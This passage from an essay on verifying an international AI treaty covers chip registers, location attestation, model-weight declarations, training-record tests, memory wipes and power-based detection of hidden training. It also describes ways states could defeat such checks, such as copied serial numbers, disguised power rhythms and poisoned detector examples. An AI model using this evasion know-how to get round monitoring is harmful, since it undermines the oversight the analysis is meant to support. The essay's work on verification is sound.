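Here *C* is the size of the prohibited run, *r* is the number of useful operations per chip per day, and *T* is the time in days. If *T* is 90 days, the longest gap between register updates under MIRI's draft, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs about 320 H100s.

Newer chips reduce the number. Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by Epoch's measure. Better algorithms also reduce it, by two-thirds each year according to the estimate cited earlier and used in the table.

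| Original size of the prohibited run | H100s | Chips 2.3 times as fast | The faster chips after two years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 320 | 140 | 16 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 320,000 | 140,000 | 16,000 |

With a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a 1% gap in accounting for a stock of 500,000 H100s would be almost 16 significant quantities. The AEC's uncertainty about its depleted uranium was similar, at 21 significant quantities. To detect one missing significant quantity, inspectors would have to account for all but about one chip in 1,600. If the ban were instead at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the same 1% gap would be less than a sixtieth of a significant quantity, so a much rougher count would be enough.

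A regime could allow for faster chips by defining the quantity in H100-equivalents. It would still have to lower the figure regularly because, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a gun-type bomb, the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year as algorithms improve.

The time limit is a matter of judgment. The quantity for the lower ban would rise to about 960 H100s if inspectors had good intelligence and could expect to find a hidden cluster within 30 days, and fall to about 80 if a cluster could run unnoticed for a year. With better methods of finding buildings, a regime could therefore tolerate a less exact count.

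### Serial numbers, samples and seals

The simplest system is a register in which owners record every chip, its location and any sale. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set one up in less than a year. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and check a random sample of the chips.

If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing or fake, the chance that a sample of *n* will include at least one of them is

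1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 declared chips are missing, inspectors who check a random sample of 300 have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 320 are missing, they would have to check about 930 to have the same chance. Checking that many is manageable, and a fair sample should be easier to draw from numbered racks than from South Africa's waste drums.

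Sampling tests only correctness. To find chips that the owner never listed, inspectors have to compare the list with the records of the companies that made and sold the chips.

A printed serial number is not enough to identify a chip. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told the US House science committee about a case that the news site The Information had uncovered. Smugglers who had already sent servers to China learned that an inspection was coming, so they copied the servers' serial numbers and attached them to other equipment for the inspectors to find.

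An electronic identity is harder to copy. Some AI chips, including the H100, contain a private key, a secret number that never needs to leave the chip. An inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public record. A relabeled machine without the key would fail this test. Inspectors could also run a short calculation on the chip to confirm it is as fast as its model should be. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips are secure against a capable government with plenty of time and physical access.

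Between visits, cameras could watch the exits and tamper-evident seals could show whether anyone had opened a rack. Seals work better for chips in storage than for chips in use, because technicians regularly open servers to replace broken parts. An inspector would have to be present for each repair, or the owner would have to film it and keep the old part.

All of this costs less if the chips are in fewer places. Gathering them into monitored sites, as MIRI's draft requires, need not change who owns or uses them, since many AI companies already rent chips in distant buildings. The main practical obstacle is electricity. An owner who has to move 10,000 H100s needs a site with 10 MW to spare, although chips that nobody plans to use could go into sealed storage without power. Moving chips can also make the count less reliable, because a truckload that disappears on the way is easy to blame on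 an accident. Inspectors would want to count the chips before they left and after they arrived.

### Chips that report their location

A chip with a secure key could also prove roughly where it is without an inspector visiting. A trusted server sends it a message and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 4 milliseconds after the message was sent must come from within 600 kilometers of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone extracts the key and puts it in a device nearer the server.

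This method suits export controls, where officials mainly want to know whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still in or near Malaysia. It is much less useful for checking a declaration by a large country. Timing might show that a chip is somewhere in eastern China, but it could hardly distinguish a chip in a declared data center from one in a secret data center 50 kilometers away.

The technology was not ready when Scher and Thiergart reviewed it in November 2024. They considered the timing itself straightforward but thought a new generation of chips secure enough to resist a state would take at least two years to develop. A separate secure processor attached to existing chips, inside a casing that destroys the chip if opened, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

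No international agreement requires chips to report their location. An exporting country could make location reporting a condition of sale, and licenses granted case by case, like those for the H200, would be well suited to this, but the condition would cover only future sales. Location reporting could help keep an initial declaration up to date, but it could not show that the declaration was complete when the state made it, because inspectors must first find the existing chips.

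### Whether chips are easier to count than uranium

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in several ways. They are separate objects, so two honest people counting the same rack will get the same number. None of the stock gets stuck inside pipes, as uranium does, and unlike a melted bomb core, a chip keeps its identity as long as it works. Chips are also expensive, so owners keep better records of them than the AEC kept of its tails. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips.

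Old records should also matter less than they did in South Africa, where inspectors had to go back fifteen years. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the year-end stock had been sold that year. Chips sold before 2022 would make up only a tiny share of today's computing power, although a few hundred forgotten chips could still be a significant quantity under the lower ban.

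AI chips are hard to count because there are many of them and they are easy to move and sell. South Africa's highly enriched uranium stayed with two state organizations, whereas chips pass through server builders, distributors, cloud companies and secondhand dealers in dozens of countries. Chips also give off no radiation and leave no particles for inspectors to find, and an AI chip in a warehouse looks like any other computer part.

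Inspectors could probably count chips more accurately than the IAEA could measure South Africa's uranium, especially in countries that import all their chips and whose suppliers cooperate. The count would probably be accurate enough for a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in most countries. Even the uncertainty about smuggling into China, some 1.3 million H100-equivalents, is only about four significant quantities at that threshold. For a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same uncertainty is about 4,000 significant quantities, and no plausible improvement in bookkeeping would reduce it to one.

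Delay makes the task harder at both levels. If the stock of computing power keeps tripling each year and better algorithms cut the significant quantity to a third each year, the accuracy inspectors need becomes nine times as strict with every year the first count is delayed.

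## Accounting for model weights and past training

Counting chips shows how much a country could train from now on, but not what it has already trained. The weights of its trained models may be the most valuable thing a state brings into an AI regime, and they take up almost no space. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which the US company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes and fit on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. A 400-gigabit-per-second data center link could send them to another building in about 16 seconds.

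The balances for uranium and chips work because removing a kilogram or a chip leaves the store short. But copying a model removes nothing, so a declared data center looks the same whether one copy exists or fifty. The owner can also encrypt a copy so it looks like random data, or shrink it by rounding its weights. At half a byte per weight, Llama 3.1 would take up about 200 gigabytes and still work fairly well.

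### What inspectors can test

Inspectors can test almost perfectly whether a particular file is the model a state declared, if the state has given them a fingerprint of the file.

A state might claim to have deleted all copies of a model. Inspectors can confirm that a particular machine is empty, but they can't confirm that nobody kept a copy on another drive, just as inspectors in South Africa could not rule out copies of the country's bomb designs.

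The hardest claim to test is that the state has declared all its models. Inspectors have no file to examine for an undeclared model, so they can only ask whether the country's chips had time to train one and whether the state could have obtained one elsewhere.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification along similar lines. Inspectors check that the declared uses of AI chips were as described, and then that there were no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centers. These checks all concern large-scale computing and do not include searching storage for undeclared files. That omission is sensible, because nobody has proposed a reliable way to do such a search.

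### What the declaration would contain

A workable declaration would record where each model came from and who has it, as well as identifying the file.

| Entry | How inspectors could test it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | Recompute it from the file | Altered versions and copies elsewhere |
| Training dates | Compare them with job logs, power records and chip deliveries | Runs that nobody logged |
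| Computing used | Re-run samples of the training | False entries outside the sample |
| Data records | Test whether the model learned from the listed data | Small additions to the data |
| Custodians | Interview them and read the access logs | People who copied the weights without permission |
| Known copies | Fingerprint each one | Copies that nobody recorded |

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A state can hand over the fingerprint without revealing the weights.

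Fingerprints would be especially useful if a treaty allowed existing models but banned new ones above a certain size. If states had to submit fingerprints of their existing models by the cut-off date, a state that later trained a banned model could not pass it off as an old one, because it could not have computed the fingerprint of a file that did not yet exist. The fingerprints would not expose a hidden model, but the state could not use that model openly without revealing that it was either undeclared or new.

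A hash is limited as an identifier because any alteration to the file, however trivial, changes it. Rounding the weights, saving them in another format or training the model for a few more minutes all produce a new hash. The declaration should therefore list every version in use and the model it came from. It also needs a lower limit, because companies save many intermediate versions of a model. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would monitor new training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and a declaration of old models could start at the same level.

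Abandoned models belong on the list too. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) allows that the final successful run may take only a small fraction of the computing used to develop a model. The rest goes into experiments and failed attempts, some of which leave behind usable weights. If a declaration covered only finished models, most of the country's past computing could remain unexplained.

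### Testing training records against a finished model

To check how a state made a model, inspectors would start with the training transcript. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines this as the training settings, the data and the checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole run to verify the transcript would take as much computing as the original and expose the owner's secrets. A dishonest owner might construct a false transcript that ends in exactly the right weights.

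*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines tests from earlier research with new ones to avoid repeating the full training run. In one of the earlier tests, the inspector takes a checkpoint, trains it on the data that the owner says came next, and compares the result with the owner's next checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because chips introduce tiny random differences. The inspector therefore divides the mismatch by the distance the weights moved between the two checkpoints, and accepts the owner's account of that stretch of training if the ratio is small.

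Choi and colleagues added a faster test that only requires running the model. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Its prediction error is called the loss, and the test measures

*M* = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on the declared text)

If the transcript is accurate, *M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that text, then slowly decline. Testing 1% of the data in each segment would take only about 1.3% as much computation as the original run, plus whatever inspectors need to re-run suspicious segments.

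Choi and colleagues also wanted to stop an owner from inventing data to fit existing weights. They proposed computing the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset itself. Changing one bit of the data would then scramble the order, and the checkpoints would no longer match the data.

The researchers tried these methods on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, and on published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion. The tests caught two simulated frauds, one that joined two separate training runs and another that invented checkpoints by averaging real ones. When the researchers secretly added data to a single segment, the memorization test didn't detect it, because an inspector can't test for text he doesn't know about. But the weights had changed by a suspiciously large amount, and re-running the segment exposed the addition.

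Another simulation involved an owner who claimed to have used more data than he had. The memorization test distinguished honest segments even from those where he had skipped only 5% of the data. This may be the most useful result for a first declaration, because a state that exaggerates the computing used for its declared models could hide another run in the excess chip-hours.

The tests are much weaker against small, concentrated changes. In a hypothetical run with 1,000 segments, 50 of them false, re-running 58 at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false one and takes about 6% of the original compute. If only 5 are false, inspectors would have to re-run about 450 segments, or 45% of the training, for the same chance. Choi and colleagues say that their method could miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that it can't yet find backdoors, which are hidden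 behaviors that a chosen input triggers. *PoTS* (2025) proposes a proof of training steps meant to detect them.

The method has two further limits for models that exist before a state joins. Its defense against invented data works only if the owner fixed the starting weights and data order in the prescribed way before training, which developers had no reason to do. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, because the data do not exist in advance. Reinforcement learning is an increasingly important part of how companies make their best models.

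### Proofs that need preparation

Later work has tried to make training records more exact and less revealing. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) tests whether detailed logs are enough to replay a training run and get identical weights. The logs are hashed so that later changes can be detected, but the inspector needs a trustworthy copy of the hashes, because an operator who controls both the logs and the hashes can change them together.

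*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Earlier systems of this kind handled models of up to about 13 billion weights and only a single step of further training. An earlier estimate was that proving a full training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

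The new proposal avoids most of that work by checking samples. Before training, the owner publishes hashes of the data, the model's design and its starting weights. During the run, the computers publish hashes of their intermediate results while a separate device records the traffic between them. The inspector then picks steps at random, and the owner must prove they match the hashes.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months to build. They have not measured the full system at that scale, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. Their first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that use only part of their weights at a time, which is a common design among the largest models.

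Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans, of which four included cryptographic proof of training and three included re-running declared work. Either method could become a good check on future training. For models that already exist, inspectors would have to rely on re-running segments of their training and testing for memorization, which they could do only if the owner had kept the data and checkpoints.

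### Proving that a machine is empty

Deletion is easier to prove for one machine than for a country. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), Perito and Tsudik introduced the first purely software-based method for proving it in 2010. The inspector sends the machine as much random data as its memory can hold, then asks for the data back. If the machine can return all of it, its memory has no room left for anything else.

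Sending enough data to fill a machine's memory takes time, so in a 2011 method the inspector sends a short seed and the machine generates the data from it. A machine could also pass the test without erasing its memory if another computer supplied the answers, so until 2019 inspectors had to assume that it was isolated. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) uses timed questions instead, so that an answer from a distant computer arrives too late.

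*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey at Amodo Design, describes tests of this method on a small Raspberry Pi computer and on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. The machine must return values from random places in memory, each within one millisecond. The server's main processor could perform about 41,000 hash calculations in that time, but reconstructing a missing value took at least 65,536, so the server could answer in time only if it had stored the values.

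Scaling up the results to a larger unit built around Nvidia's GB200 chips suggests that wiping the unit's working memory would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its 15 terabytes of disk could take more than 24 hours, because the disk in the test slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed. All of the memory and disk has to be full at the same moment, or the operator could move a model from one disk to another during the test. The program itself needs some memory, which samdorey expects to reduce to less than one gigabyte, about an eight-hundredth of the space Llama 3.1 takes up.

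Showing that a machine has been wiped does not prove that the model is gone, and under the IAEA's test of destruction, a single surviving copy would mean that the model had not been destroyed. Researchers have also worked on "unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a model but does not destroy the model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes a method of proving unlearning from training logs, but owners could cheat by altering some of the logged steps.

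Erasure is more useful as a starting point for monitoring. If inspectors wipe a data center and then record everything that enters, any undeclared model inside must have left a trace in the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the recording step, in which a device takes hashes of all traffic in and out, and the operator must later show that its declared work matches them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines such evidence with repeated calculations, resource accounting, and memory wipes. This could support a claim of completeness for one building from the day of the wipe, but not for earlier years or other buildings.

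### A history of past computing

For earlier years, the nearest equivalent to the IAEA's capacity assessment of the Y-plant is a history of how the country's chips were used. Scher and Thiergart describe a version of this, called compute accounting, for monitored data centers. The operator keeps a register of chip activity, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for were too few for a violation. For a first declaration, inspectors would have to reconstruct the register for a period when nobody was monitoring.

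Suppose a country had 100,000 chips for two years, and each could perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Two years is about 6.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so together they could have supplied

100,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 6.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

If reliable logs account for 95% of this, the other 5% comes to about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Outsiders estimate that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The missing 5% would be enough for about six such runs, or for three the size of Llama 3.1's.

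| Size of one run | Share of the two-year total | Time on all 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, MIRI's cap on further training of old models | 0.004% | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, MIRI's ban on new training | 0.04% | 7 hours |
| 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, GPT-4 | 0.8% | 6 days |
| 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Llama 3.1 | 1.5% | 11 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the higher proposed ban | 40% | 290 days |

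Logs that account for 95% of the computing would rule out a secret run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on these chips. They would have to account for more than 99% to rule out another training run the size of GPT-4's, and more than 99.96% to rule out a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. No company is likely to have kept records that complete for its own purposes.

The chips may have sat idle for that 5% and produced nothing, so unexplained time is not evidence of secret training. The more dangerous mistake is to accept the operator's log as proof that the chips were idle, because an operator hiding a run could falsify it. Power records help check the log, because an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one.

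Running finished models for customers is harder to check. It can consist of millions of short requests whose contents the company may have deleted for privacy. Suppose this work took up half of the computing over the two years and inspectors can confirm only nine-tenths of it. The unexplained share then doubles from 5% to 10%, enough computing to train GPT-4 twelve times. Reinforcement learning is also hard to distinguish from serving customers, because a model in training spends much of its time producing answers.

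Lost logs can hinder verification as much as false ones. If one month of logs out of 24 is missing, 4.2% of the total compute is unaccounted for, enough to train GPT-4 five times. Inspectors could try to reconstruct that month's use from electricity bills and customers' invoices, but whatever they can't reconstruct has to remain unaccounted for, even if a disk failure really did destroy the logs.

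The calculation also depends on how fast the chips ran. An efficient training run might use 50% of an H100's full speed instead of 40%, and training in 8-bit arithmetic could nearly double the speed again. Inspectors can limit the resulting error by doing the accounts in chip-hours and converting only the unexplained hours into FLOP. In the example, 88 million of the 1.75 billion chip-hours are unexplained. A 25% error in speed then changes the estimate of unexplained FLOP by 25%, rather than adding 25% of the country's total computing to it.

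Inspectors also need to know when each chip started running. If the country had built up steadily from no chips to 100,000 over the two years, the total would be half as large.

The distribution of the missing hours also matters. The same 88 million chip-hours could come from 5,000 chips running throughout, all 100,000 running for 36 days, or a few idle minutes between jobs. Scattered minutes would once have been nearly useless for a large training run. They are more of a concern now because, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out, some newer methods keep training when groups of chips drop out.

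### Models that came from elsewhere

Even a complete record of a country's computing would not cover models trained by others. Anyone can download an openly released model, and no state can list all the copies. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Its weights are public, so a country with no large data center could have a model trained with about five times the compute that MIRI's limit allows for new training.

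An international body could keep a common list of fingerprints for such models, so that states would need to declare only their modified versions. MIRI's cap on further training, which equals 2% of the compute originally used to train gpt-oss-120B, would apply to these versions too.

If a model's weights are stolen, the owner may not know that the copy exists. According to *CloakLM* (2026), anyone with access to the same hardware could read a model's weights while it is running, even if the software around it is secure. The owner could then honestly provide a list of custodians and copies that is incomplete.

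A thief would also be unlikely to volunteer the information, although a promise of immunity might help, as with smuggled chips. Inspectors could detect an unaltered stolen copy by comparing fingerprints from two countries, but changing a single number in the weights would prevent a match. Inspectors would then have to compare the weights themselves, which both countries would resist.

Weights stored in foreign data centers need a separate rule. If states had to declare only what is on their territory, a company could keep its models out of its home country's declaration by moving them abroad the day before the cut-off. The home country should declare every model its companies control, wherever the models are stored, and the host country should declare the storage contract. The host may see only encrypted files, so it could confirm that they are there but not what they contain.

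A developer can also imitate a model without its weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft technical document on limiting the practice, accepts that someone with ordinary permission to use a model may still train another model on its responses. The imitation has different weights and a different fingerprint, and it may have needed far less computing than its abilities suggest because someone else had already trained the original. A declaration should name any model whose answers made up a substantial part of the training data, and inspectors could compare that entry with the records of heavy users kept by the company that developed the named model.

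### Whether hidden weights defeat the regime

A declaration of weights may still be useful even though a state can keep its best model in a safe, where inspectors are unlikely to find it. The model does nothing while it is stored, and using it on a large scale or training it further takes chips, which inspectors have a much better chance of finding.

How much this helps depends on what a single copy can do. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the full-size Llama 3.1 needs at least 11 of them. MIRI's draft leaves groups of up to 16 unmonitored, so a state could run one hidden copy on chips it would not have to declare. With 100,000 chips, it could run 6,250 copies at 16 chips per copy. Monitoring would prevent the state from secretly replacing thousands of researchers with AI, but not from asking one copy for help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

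Scher and colleagues accept that if running an existing model could cause a catastrophe, a regime would have to control its use as well as new training. Their plan keeps existing models available because they considered the models of 2025 safe enough. A state that joined later would bring newer models, and someone would have to judge whether those were safe enough too.

A small group could also do further training. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would reach MIRI's cap for old models in about six months. A patient state could therefore break that rule without using any site the treaty requires it to declare.

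In large data centers, inspectors need to distinguish further training from permitted use. Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text but not the much larger updates that training across many groups requires.

Electricity use could give an independent warning. Training repeats the same cycle of work, which makes a data center's power demand rise and fall in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a program that looks for this rhythm in simulated power readings. The program caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

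Only one of eight ways to hide training defeated the detection program. By greatly varying the amount of work in each cycle, an operator could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but the program still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model. The results are promising but come from simulations, and detection needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

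Power monitoring also depends on an honest declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector that learns what declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. It caught every undeclared training run that the operator had not slowed down. But if an operator included some training in the examples used to build the detector, the detector could learn to treat training as normal. In one test, full further training that made up 7% of the examples was enough to hide more training of the same kind.

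Hidden weights weaken a verification regime without making it useless. Inspectors can't find the file that holds the weights, but they have a fair chance of noticing when someone uses it on thousands of chips.

### Records to preserve before accession

The computing history can only be as good as the records that survive. The AEC happened to keep its operating logs for fifteen years, but AI companies have little reason to keep theirs for that long. A state preparing to join should order the owners of large data centers to preserve:

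- the dates when each chip arrived, started work, failed or left;
- job logs that show which chips worked on what, when and for whom;
- power and cooling readings at the finest interval available;
- invoices and contracts for rented computing, including abroad;
- the code, settings, random seeds, data order, data hashes and checkpoints of every large training run, including abandoned ones;
- storage and network logs that show who copied or deleted weights;
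- records of any large collection of answers from other models.

Checkpoints take up the most storage, but the amount is manageable. Choi and colleagues saved one every 1,000 steps, or 18 in all. Eighteen copies of Llama 3.1's weights would fill about 15 terabytes, the disk space of a single GB200 unit. Checkpoints that let inspectors restart training would be several times larger because they also hold the training program's working values.

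For ordinary users' requests, companies could keep the times, the chips used and the amount of computing, and delete the text. That would be enough for the accounts and would protect people's privacy.

Inspectors should not rely on the chips' own records of past use. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that whoever controls the server can reset or forge its counters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed tamper-proof processor that would record how much computing a chip did and on what data, but it could not record what happened before it was installed. The best evidence about earlier years will be records from parties with different interests, such as the electricity company, the cloud customer and the chip supplier.

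The order to preserve records should take effect when negotiations begin, because companies may routinely delete years of logs before a treaty enters into force. They could immediately submit hashes of the preserved files to a body that the other states trust, and keep the files themselves until inspectors had a legal right to read them. The hashes would prevent anyone from rewriting the logs undetected once the terms of the treaty were clear, but they would not expose entries that were false from the start.
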